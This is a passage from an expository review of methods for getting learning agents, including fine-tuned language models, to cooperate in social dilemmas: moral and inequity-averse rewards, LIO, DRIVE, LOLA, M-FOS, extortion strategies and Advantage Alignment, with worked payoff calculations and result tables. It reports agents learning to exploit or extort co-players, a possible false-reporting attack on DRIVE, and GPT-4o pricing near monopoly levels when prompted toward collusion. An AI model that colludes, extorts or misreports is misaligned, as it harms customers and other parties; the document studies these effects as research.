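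They also fixed the agent's strategy and trained a new, selfish learner against it in Coins. The learner came to cooperate, whereas learners trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. So independent learning can lead to cooperation if the co-player already rewards it. They couldn't repeat this test in Pong, where training was unstable.

### An agent that sees only its own reward

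Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent needs the co-player's reward for each outcome to calculate debits. A firm's agent will rarely have this information about another firm. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built an agent that observes the state of the game and both players' actions, but only its own reward.

The agent learns a function Q(s, a, b), which estimates its own long-run reward when it takes action a and the co-player takes action b in situation s. It also learns to predict the co-player's reply, b̂(a), to each action it might take. It then puts itself in the co-player's place by swapping the two actions in its own Q-function. For its cooperative policy, it adds the result, multiplied by a weight α:

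Q(s, a, b) + αQ(s, b̂(a), a).

For its defecting policy it subtracts the same kind of term, and so learns to hurt the co-player as well as help itself.

In one round of the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. When α is 1, the agent values each outcome at its own payoff plus its partner's. If it expects cooperation, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting 4 + 0 = 4. If it expects defection, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting 1 + 1 = 2. The cooperative policy therefore cooperates even with a defector. When Morri and colleagues paired this policy with an agent that learned selfishly through PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy earned 0.7 a round and the PPO agent earned 3.7.

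The agent therefore needs to switch policies too. After each move, it compares how much the co-player's action is worth to it with how much it would expect from a co-player following its own cooperative policy. It adds up the shortfalls and defects for a fixed number of steps if the total passes a threshold. The developer sets that number in advance, so the punishment is not guaranteed to outweigh the gain from defecting.

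Morri and colleagues tested the switching agent against PPO in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a stag hunt and a traveler's dilemma with claims from 2 to 10. They either trained both of the agent's policies beforehand and froze them, or had the agent learn them while playing. The table shows the two players' combined reward per round.

| | Best possible | Two PPO agents | Frozen agent with PPO | Learning agent with PPO |
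|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| **Stag hunt** | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| **Traveler's dilemma** | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The learning agent's result is more striking because it had no head start over the selfish learner it got to cooperate. In self-play, copies of the agent with the cooperative policy reached the highest total reward in all three games, even when the two players had different payoffs. They also beat QMIX, a method that trains on both players' combined reward. That comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma always raises the combined reward, so QMIX should have learned to cooperate easily.

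The agent did less well in CleanUp-Lite, a game on a small grid with an orchard and a river. Apples earn a point each but grow more slowly as the river fills with dirt, and cleaning the river earns nothing. Players can also zap each other. Two PPO agents earned a combined 14 on average. PPO earned 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the version that always cooperates, although these differences are small compared with the variation between the five runs. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, nearly twice as many as the version that always cooperates. Zapping is a poor way to encourage cleaning because it interrupts the player who might have cleaned the river.

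### Defection, bad luck and incompetence

A player that leaves the river dirty may be free riding, or it may not have learned that cleaning makes apples grow. It may also be doing its share, since the best arrangement can be for one player to clean while the other picks apples. Morri and colleagues' agent can't tell these cases apart because it measures only its own loss.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent is better at telling defection from bad luck or clumsiness, because it measures what the co-player stood to gain. Simulating many continuations removes most of the luck, and a clumsy move that benefits nobody adds nothing to the debit. But the agent can't distinguish a player who takes the wrong coin by mistake from one who takes it deliberately. Small errors in the agent's own estimates also add up over a long game and can trigger punishment when nobody has defected. Lerer and Peysakhovich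 found this a serious problem when they tried to replace the slow simulations with a learned estimate.

Some wrongful punishment is tolerable. Learners came to cooperate in Coins even though they started with no skill and must have taken many coins by accident. A developer can reduce wrongful punishment by raising the threshold for punishing, but a careful defector can then take more before the agent responds. Longer punishments deter defection better, but they also lower both players' rewards more each time the agent is wrong.

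## Rewarding agents for the welfare of others

Tit-for-tat and similar strategies are meant to make cooperation serve an agent's existing goal. A more direct remedy is to change the goal. Independent learning ends in defection because defecting raises the agent's own payoff, so a developer can instead train the agent on a reward that cooperation raises. This changes the training reward but not the payoffs that the agent's user receives.

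### Counting the co-player's payoff

The simplest choice is to reward the agent with the sum of both players' payoffs, which makes cooperation the dominant move. With the standard payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), an agent facing a cooperator scores 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Facing a defector, it scores 5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting.

A developer can also count the co-player's payoff only in part, by giving it a weight w. Cooperating with a cooperator then scores 3 + 3w, and defecting scores 5, so cooperation is better when

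w > (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

Against a defector, cooperating scores 5w and defecting scores 1 + w, so cooperation is better when

w > (P − S)/(T − P) = 1/4.

Cooperation is therefore dominant only when w is above 2/3. A moderate concern for others can be worse than none, because an agent with w between 1/4 and 2/3 does the opposite of tit-for-tat. It cooperates with defectors, who gain a lot from its help, and defects against cooperators.

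Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, do a similar calculation for players who keep a share s of their payoffs and divide the rest among the others. In the standard game, cooperation is dominant when s is below 3/5, which is equivalent to w > 2/3. In a public goods game with n players and multiplier r, s must be below r/n. With r = 2, players can keep almost half their payoffs in a group of four but less than 2% in a group of a hundred, where an equal split would leave them 1%. Larger groups don't always need so much sharing. If each player's cooperation helps only one neighbour, it's enough for that neighbour to share with the player who helps.

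Nobody can work out such thresholds by hand for games with long sequences of actions, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for them by experiment in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They trained seven agents on their own rewards, then gradually raised the weight on the others' rewards. In Commons Harvest, agents pick apples from patches that regrow more slowly as they empty and never regrow once bare. The group collected 295 apples on average when w was 1/3 and 540 when w was 0.4. In Clean Up, a seven-player game similar to the river-cleaning game CleanUp-Lite, the best result came at w = 0.5. In one run, an agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of the others'.

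In a check of these results with newly trained agents, partial weights on others' rewards did better than full ones. An agent whose reward depends equally on seven agents' actions has trouble learning which of its own actions helped, and it may learn to do little while the others work.

### Penalising inequality

People often dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones who lose by them. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built this into agents' rewards with a formula from behavioural economics. If agent i receives r_i in a group of N, its training reward is

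r_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where the sums run over the other agents. The number α sets the penalty for being behind, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy, and β sets the penalty for being ahead, which they liken to guilt.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula changes only the unequal outcomes. A lone defector scores 5 − 5β and a lone cooperator scores −5α. Against a cooperator, cooperating is better when 3 > 5 − 5β, or β > 2/5. Against a defector, defecting is always better, since −5α is always less than 1. When β is above 2/5, the game is therefore a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

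The table shows an agent's training reward for cooperating and then for defecting.

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff only** | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 |
| **Sum of both payoffs** | 6 / 5 | 5 / 2 |
| **Weight of 1/2 on the co-player** | 4.5 / 5 | 2.5 / 1.5 |
| **Inequity aversion, α = β = 1/2** | 3 / 2.5 | −2.5 / 1 |

Hughes and colleagues tested the idea with groups of five agents in two games much like Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Agents could fine each other, which reduced the fining agent's reward by 1 and the fined agent's by 50. Because agents receive rewards at different times, the formula compared running totals that gave progressively less weight to older rewards.

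Guilt worked in the river game, where groups of guilty agents ended up with two members doing most of the cleaning. Envy didn't help there, because fining an idle agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In the harvesting game, envy worked much better than guilt, even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent fined the others for overpicking. But the fines used up a large part of the group's gains.

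The timing of the penalty also mattered, since the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed it. An ordinary learner has to connect picking an apple now with an empty orchard hundreds of steps later, whereas an inequity-averse learner receives the penalty almost at once.

### Moral rewards for a language model

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied the same approach to a language model. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with rewards taken from two traditions in moral philosophy:

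- **Utilitarian.** The model's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs.
- **Deontological.** The model pays a fixed penalty if it defects when the co-player's last move was to cooperate. Every other move scores zero.

After a co-player defects, the utilitarian reward still encourages cooperation, but the deontological reward is the same whether the agent cooperates or defects. The deontological reward also does not discourage two players from defecting for ever, since neither is betraying a cooperator.

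The model trained against tit-for-tat in some runs and against another learning model in others. Tennant and colleagues also trained a model on its own payoffs until it played selfishly, then switched it to a moral reward. They found that it could unlearn the selfish strategy. This matters for developers whose starting model has already had a lot of ordinary reward training.

Some of the learned strategies carried over to four other matrix games. An and Du (2026) object in *MoralReason* that these games are too similar to the training game to prove that the model learned a general principle. The trained model was also sensitive to the order of the labels for the two moves, which suggests that it had partly learned a habit tied to the labels.

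### Training on computed choices

A developer who knows what an agent should value can also work out the right choices in advance and train the model to imitate them. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They chose a utility function, solved simple economic games for the choices that maximise it, and fine-tuned the model on a small set of examples containing those choices and the reasoning behind them. They trained one version of the model using a purely selfish utility function and another using that of *homo moralis*, a type of agent that also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

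*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) gives the formula for this type, which comes from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull. If π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y, the agent's utility is

(1 − k)π(x, y) + kπ(x, x),

where k, between 0 and 1, is its degree of morality. In the standard game, cooperating with a cooperator gives 3 and defecting gives 5(1 − k) + k, so cooperation is better when k is above 1/2. Against a defector, cooperating gives 3k and defecting gives 1, so k only has to be above 1/3. Once again there is a middle range in which the agent helps defectors and exploits cooperators.

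Before this training, GPT-4o cooperated more than a selfish player would and responded little to changes in payoffs. Both fine-tuned versions followed their utility functions more consistently. Lu and colleagues then tested all three models in a pricing game with two sellers. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o set prices close to the monopoly level, the selfish version set lower prices, and the moral version set the lowest, though still above the competitive level. When the prompt stressed competition, the selfish version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged well below it.

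This is good for customers, but the formula doesn't explain it. A seller who asks what would happen if both sellers acted alike should prefer high prices, because both earn more that way. With the profits from the two-price version of Calvano and colleagues' market, a *homo moralis* seller with k above about 0.45 would always charge the monopoly price. The fine-tuned model may have learned from its examples a broader idea of moral behaviour that includes customers. If so, the training had a better result than it was designed to produce, and a developer could not have predicted that result from the utility function.

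### Transfer beyond games

*Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports a more demanding test of transfer. The researchers fine-tuned language models with explicit moral rewards on games described only in numbers, then tested them in interactive environments unrelated to the games. The fine-tuned models took up to 35% fewer harmful actions.

The improvement appeared only after training on iterated public goods games. Training on pairwise games of reciprocity, a family that includes the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, did not transfer. The difficulty of the training game also had to match the model's ability. One possible explanation is that a model can solve a pairwise game with a narrow rule about the co-player's last move, which has no counterpart in most other tasks, while a public goods game rewards attention to how an action affects the group. The result doesn't show that the models became good at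 cooperating, since a model can avoid harmful actions and still be easy to exploit.

An and Du trained a model on moral dilemmas instead of games. They took 680 scenarios on which human annotators disagreed, each with two possible actions, and had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each one as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist. They then rewarded Qwen-3-4B, a small open model, for matching one framework's decisions and style of reasoning. The training generalised to scenarios the model had not seen, where its score for the chosen framework rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology, on a scale where the scores for all three frameworks add up to 1. However, nobody in these scenarios can respond to the model's choice, so the scenarios leave out the problem of how to treat a defector.

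### Agents that learn to reward each other

In all these methods the developer sets the reward. Agents can also learn to reward one another during training. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, call their version LIO. Besides its policy, each agent has an incentive function, a second neural network that looks at what the others do and decides how much reward to send them. Training repeats four steps:

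1. The agents play a game, and each receives its ordinary reward plus whatever the others send.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more of this total.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function so that the others' updates bring it more ordinary reward, minus a charge for the rewards it sends.

The third and fourth steps distinguish LIO from simply adding a "give reward" action to the game. A gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates, usually in later games, so an ordinary learner never connects its gift with the benefit. LIO calculates this connection, which makes it a form of opponent shaping.

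In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can make cooperation the dominant strategy for its co-player by sending it more than 2 points for cooperating and nothing for defecting. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation in a simplified, memoryless version of the repeated game. They also tested a game in which one agent must lose 1 point to pull a lever so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. Ordinary learners never earned a positive reward, while LIO agents consistently found the best outcome. But each agent has to observe or estimate what the others see, do and earn, and to know that they learn by reinforcement. The rewards are also training signals, so sending one doesn't reduce the sender's payoff in the game, whereas making an enforceable payment would.

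Incentives that work at one scale of payoffs can fail at another. If every payoff in the standard game is multiplied by ten, a reward of 2.5 for cooperating no longer outweighs the temptation to defect, which grows from 2 to 20. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRIVE, a method for payoffs that change during training. An agent whose last move went at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reward it was sent. The agent adds this difference to its own training reward, and the neighbour subtracts it.

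Suppose one player keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector reports 5 and the cooperator's average is 0, so the difference is −5. The defector then receives a training reward of 0 and the cooperator receives 5. Cooperation is then dominant, and it stays dominant if all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount.

The swap does less to deter occasional defection. After a long run of mutual cooperation, the victim's average is still close to 3, so a first defection leaves the defector with about 5 + (3 − 5) = 3, almost the same as cooperating would have earned.

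Altmann and colleagues changed the payoffs in four ways during training, in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four players, and in a harvesting game with twelve. DRIVE maintained cooperation except for brief dips when the payoffs shrank almost to zero. LIO held up in four-player Coins but deteriorated in the other games. Inequity aversion failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma even before the payoffs changed, but this comparison is hardly fair, because the researchers set β to 0.05, as Hughes and colleagues had, and the payoffs in this version of the game require β to be above 1/3 for cooperation.

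DRIVE also depends on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could send false replies and penalize a co-player that had done nothing wrong.

### Exploitation and competing developers

An agent trained on the sum of payoffs cooperates whatever its co-player does, so a defector can exploit it. Its training reward is still fairly high when this happens, at 5 a round compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. Backmann and colleagues review studies of moral training in language models that found the same trade-off, with agents that cooperated more also being more exposed to selfish co-players. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", because cooperation in the river game needed nearly everyone to be guilty.

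Competing developers therefore have little reason to build such agents, or to sell assistants that put the common good first. Yang and colleagues rule out a shared reward partly because self-interested parties may not adopt it, and Willis and colleagues raise the same objection to added rewards in general. The objection is much weaker when one developer trains all the agents, as with a fleet of warehouse robots.

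A conditional moral reward partly answers it. Suppose a developer adds Tennant and colleagues' deontological penalty to the agent's own payoff. After the co-player cooperates, defecting gains at most 2 points in that round, so a penalty above 2 makes cooperation the better move. After the co-player defects, there is no penalty, so defection is still better. An agent that maximises this reward one round at a time will play tit-for-tat if it starts by cooperating.

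A developer who expects rivals to use this conditional reward does best by using it too. Over a hundred rounds against such a rival, its agent earns 300 points, compared with 104 for an agent that always defects. If the rival's agent always defects, the developer loses only one point by using the conditional reward. Like tit-for-tat, though, the agent still has trouble with accidental defections, and the reward offers no protection in a single round with a stranger, because there is no earlier move to respond to.

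*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) describes a learner that changes its strategy to raise the pair's total payoff when the two players are earning about the same, and to narrow the gap when they are not. When both players are defecting, it starts to cooperate occasionally, even though this lowers its own payoff. It can then make its cooperation depend on the co-player's, until a selfish learner's best response is to cooperate too.

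In a repeated game where cooperating gives the co-player twice what the cooperator gives up, only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, but most pairs did when one of the two was this fairness-minded learner. *Alignment Propagation*, by Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, explores a similar idea with language models. A single agent fine-tuned to cooperate spreads cooperation to untrained agents by talking and negotiating with them.

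McAvoy and colleagues also let players switch to whichever learning rule had earned more. Selfish learning lost its dominance in most of the classic two-player games when players switched rules much less often than they adjusted their strategies. When they did both at a similar pace, selfish learning won because the fairness-minded learner had no time to benefit from its early sacrifices. A developer who judges an agent by its first few weeks of profits may therefore abandon it before its co-players have learned to cooperate.

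## Training agents to influence how others learn

Moral rewards make an agent cooperate by changing its goal. Opponent shaping keeps the goal selfish but makes the agent account for how its moves affect what its co-player learns, an effect that independent learners mistakenly ignore. LIO agents do something similar by sending each other rewards, but the methods below mostly rely on the ordinary moves of the game.

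### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first such method, LOLA. Let θ₁ be the numbers that define the agent's policy and θ₂ those that define its co-player's, and let V₁ and V₂ be the two players' expected long-run payoffs. A naive learner, meaning an agent trained by independent learning, changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂) while θ₂ stays put. A LOLA agent works out its update differently:

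1. It predicts the co-player's next learning step, assuming that the co-player is a naive learner with learning rate η: Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂.
2. It asks what its own payoff will be after that step: V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).
3. Because the step is small, it approximates this payoff by V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.
4. It finds how this changes with its own policy, holding ∂V₁/∂θ₂ constant, and moves in the direction

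∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

A naive learner follows only the first term. The extra term is how much the agent would gain from a change in the co-player's policy, multiplied by how much the agent can alter the direction of the co-player's learning. It therefore favors behavior that teaches the co-player to do what benefits the agent.

Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2, and the co-player cooperates at random half the time. The agent cooperates with probability p after the co-player cooperates and q after it defects, and both start at 0.5. The co-player's payoff changes at a rate of 2(p − q) − 1 as it cooperates more. This rate is −1 at the start, so the co-player is learning to defect. The agent can weaken that tendency by raising p or lowering q, and it gains 2 points each time the co-player cooperates instead of defecting. The extra term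 is therefore +4η for p and −4η for q. The naive term is −0.5 for both, since cooperating loses the agent a point and each case comes up half the time. If η is 0.25, the agent raises p at a rate of 0.5 and lowers q at a rate of 1.5, moving towards tit-for-tat. If η is below 1/8, the naive term outweighs the extra term for p, so p falls too.

The agent needs memory for this to work. In a single round with the standard payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), the extra term is −η(4 − p), where p is now the agent's overall chance of cooperating. The term is negative because a co-player learns to defect faster when the agent cooperates more, so a LOLA agent without memory would learn to defect even faster than a naive one.

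Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The table shows the payoff per round for the learner named at the left.

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
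| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

Two LOLA agents end up cooperating, whereas two naive learners end up defecting. A developer also earns more by using LOLA whichever method its rival uses, which wasn't true of the unconditional moral rewards. A naive learner, too, earns more against LOLA than against another naive learner.

In a separate set of 50 runs, Foerster and colleagues judged LOLA agents to be playing tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. The figure for naive learners is probably too high. If a fifth of the naive pairs had been cooperating, their average payoff would have been about −1.8, but it was −1.98. When LOLA agents had to estimate the derivatives from sampled games, as most real learners would, their average payoff fell from −1.06 to −1.17.

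LOLA agents also learned to cooperate in Coins, a game where cooperating means leaving coins of the other player's color alone. They took their own color about 80% of the time, while naive learners took every coin they could reach. However, these LOLA agents could read each other's network weights, which competing firms would probably not allow. When the agents had to infer the other player's policy from its moves, they took their own color only about 60% of the time.

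When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behavior "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can steer the other without having to adapt to being steered. The mistake did little harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it led to heavy losses when *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested LOLA in the game of Chicken. In this game, two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1, but if neither swerves, both lose 100. A LOLA agent learns to drive straight so that its co-player learns to swerve. This earned it 0.94 points against a naive learner, close to the maximum of 1, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96.

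Several later methods fix some of these problems. COLA searches for update rules that stay consistent when both players are shaping each other. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduces an update that doesn't depend on how a policy is represented as numbers.

### Extortion

An agent that can teach its co-player to cooperate may not need to cooperate fully itself. In *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that a player can do this with a fixed strategy that remembers only the previous round.

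Under the standard payoffs, mutual defection earns each player 1. Player X wants its gain over that payoff to be three times player Y's. After each round, X subtracts three times Y's gain from its own and divides the result by 26. If X cooperated in that round, it adds 1. The final number is its probability of cooperating in the next round.

| Last round | X's gain minus three times Y's | X's chance of cooperating next |
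|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| **Only X cooperated** | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| **Only Y cooperated** | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The numbers in the middle column, divided by 26, are the amounts by which X's chance of cooperating differs from its last move. X's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so these amounts must average zero over a long game. The middle column therefore also averages zero, so X's average gain is exactly three times Y's, however Y plays.

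If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. Y earns 3 in those seven rounds and nothing in the other four, an average of about 1.91 per round. X earns 3 in the seven rounds and 5 in the other four, an average of about 3.73. If Y always defects, both average 1. Y's best reply is to cooperate in every round, although this gives X nearly twice as much as Y.

Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, because the recipe produces it if X asks for an equal gain and divides by 5 instead of 26. If X instead demands five times Y's gain, X averages 3.94 and Y averages 1.59. As X demands a larger multiple, its average approaches 4.33, but Y's approaches 1, where Y would have no reason to cooperate. Extortion also fails against itself. If each player's gain must be three times the other's, both gains must be zero, so two extortioners earn 1 each.

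Press and Dyson simulated a learner that repeatedly adjusted its strategy to raise its own score against a fixed extortioner demanding a fivefold share. In every case, the learner ended up giving the extortioner the highest score the extortioner could get. A player who understands that the extortioner might change its strategy can instead refuse to cooperate until offered a better deal. Refusing hurts both players, and it gains the player nothing if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention.

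People don't reliably resist extortion either. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer strategies. More than half of the extortionate strategies averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Extortion did better than a generous strategy when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. *Outlearning extortioners* argues, more hopefully, that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

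### The co-player's training as a game

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. Lu and colleagues wanted an agent that could plan over the co-player's whole course of learning, without a formula for how it learns. Their method, M-FOS, treats each complete iterated game as a single move in a larger game:

1. The agent looks at both players' current policies.
2. It chooses its own policy for the next iterated game.
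3. The two play that game, and the agent's payoff from it is its reward for the move.
4. The co-player updates its policy by whatever method it uses.

This happens 100 times. The agent then trains on its total payoff from all 100 games, using PPO or a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many candidate agents and keeps the best. It doesn't need to know the co-player's learning rule, because it learns by trial and error how its choices affect what the co-player does later. In Coins, where the policies are large neural networks, the agent sees only records of play.

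The table shows the results in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used.

| Co-player | M-FOS agent | Co-player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| **LOLA agent** | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| **Another M-FOS agent** | −1.01 | −1.01 |

An extortioner can't push a sensible co-player's payoff below −2, because the co-player can guarantee at least that much by always defecting. M-FOS pushed a naive learner below −2 by exploiting how slowly it learned. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. Each time the learner adjusted, it was responding to a policy that M-FOS had already dropped.

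To remove this advantage, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a co-player that could see its next policy and work out a best reply. The agent then learned a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and earned −0.71. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists this among cases of AI rediscovering human ideas, along with LOLA's discovery of tit-for-tat, which surprised LOLA's creators.

The result against LOLA depends on the algorithm used to train M-FOS. The table's figures against LOLA come from the genetic algorithm, which found an agent that exploits LOLA, and the rest come from PPO. With PPO, M-FOS and LOLA earned −1.03 and −1.02, which is almost full cooperation, even though the method, the game and the agent's reward were the same.

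M-FOS agents didn't learn to cooperate with each other automatically. Two M-FOS agents trained together are again independent learners, one level up. Lu and colleagues expected such training to be unstable, so they first trained each agent against naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. The final policies were mostly tit-for-tat. In Coins, two M-FOS agents scored about 21 each, compared with 4 for two PPO agents. Against a PPO agent, M-FOS scored 44 and PPO scored −25.

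Leonardos and Du (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, use a computer search to find the learning rule itself. The rule it found doesn't use the co-player's policy or parameters. It ranked first in their tournament, both on average score and in games between copies of itself.

### Advantage Alignment

Neither LOLA nor M-FOS suits a large language model. According to Piche and colleagues, the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that square is about 49 billion billion. M-FOS requires repeating a co-player's training many times.

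Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper method. Like its forerunner *LOQA* (2024), it steers the co-player by changing how well the co-player's actions pay, and skips the calculation of how its parameters will move. It rests on two assumptions about the co-player:

- It learns to maximise its own long-run payoff.
- It chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the long-run payoff it expects from that action. If β is 1, an action worth one more point is about 2.7 times as likely.

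Suppose an earlier action by the co-player helped the agent. The agent benefits if the co-player repeats that action more often, and by the second assumption the co-player will do so if the action leads to a higher payoff for itself. So the agent should now choose moves that benefit the co-player. If the earlier action hurt the agent, the agent should choose moves that keep the co-player from gaining by it.

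To turn this into a training rule, Duque and colleagues use a standard quantity called the advantage, which is how much better a round's moves turn out for a player than that player could have expected on average in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive. Let Aₜ be the agent's advantage in round t and Bₜ the co-player's. Advantage Alignment replaces Aₜ with

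Aₜ + βγ · Hₜ · Bₜ, where Hₜ = γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …

Hₜ is a running record of how well things have gone for the agent, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes older rounds count for less. The sign of the added term depends on this record and on how the agent's move affects the co-player:

| | The move helps the co-player (Bₜ > 0) | The move hurts the co-player (Bₜ < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Things have gone well for the agent (Hₜ > 0)** | more likely | less likely |
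| **Things have gone badly for the agent (Hₜ < 0)** | less likely | more likely |

For example, suppose β is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for the co-player. If the record is +2, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.45 × 2 × 2 = 0.8, and training makes cooperation more likely. If the record is −2, the modified advantage is −2.8, and training makes cooperation less likely than selfish learning would.

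The rule resembles a reward that gives the co-player's payoff a weight w, except that the weight is βγHₜ, which rises when the agent has been doing well and turns negative when it has been doing badly. Because the weight can change, the agent learns to stop helping a defector instead of continuing as it would with a fixed positive weight.

Duque and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on the policies, LOLA's extra term also reduces to multiplying the two players' advantages. They also prove that their own added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't move players away from one they have reached. Mutual defection is such an equilibrium, so if training starts there, the extra term doesn't help the agents leave it.

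With several co-players, the rule adds one such term for each, as *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets out.

In a 16-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents that could remember the whole game learned something close to tit-for-tat. In Coins, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and constant defectors could not exploit them. They did about as well as LOQA there. In a bargaining game, agents trained with PPO on both players' summed rewards did well with each other, but selfish PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents avoided being exploited. In sample games with a copy, they began by defecting and moved towards cooperation over several rounds, so unlike tit-for-tat they aren't always "nice" in Axelrod's sense.

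The hardest test was a seven-player version of the apple-picking game Commons Harvest in which each agent sees only the pixels around it. Five copies of the tested agent shared the bushes with two greedy agents. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline agent trained for a billion steps scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 and the best other method averaged 0.94. Its agents kept more bushes alive for longer. But the score comes from the best of ten training runs, following the rules of the contest that introduced the test, so it doesn't show how often a run succeeds.

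### Teaching a language model to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen-2.5-7B in the same three games where ordinary training had made every model greedy. The model played an older version of itself in half of its training games. They ran the training with eight random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices.

In the disguised Prisoner's Dilemma, the model learned tit-for-tat. It cooperated with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round to a defector. The table gives the average payoffs in the two bargaining games, with the first-named player's payoff first. In Trust-and-Split, the "cooperators" are models trained on summed rewards, and the "defectors" are models trained on their own rewards. In Split No-Comm, both follow fixed rules.

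| | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| **Advantage Alignment with a copy** | 109.8 / 109.8 | 41.6 / 41.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment with a cooperator** | 134 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment with a defector** | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| **Cooperator with a defector** | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| **Defector with a defector** | 82.5 / 82.5 | 27.5 / 27.5 |

The models trained on summed rewards earned 49.9 out of a possible 50 with each other in Trust-and-Split, but a defector playing against them earned nearly three times as much as they did. The Advantage Alignment models lost only a little to defectors.

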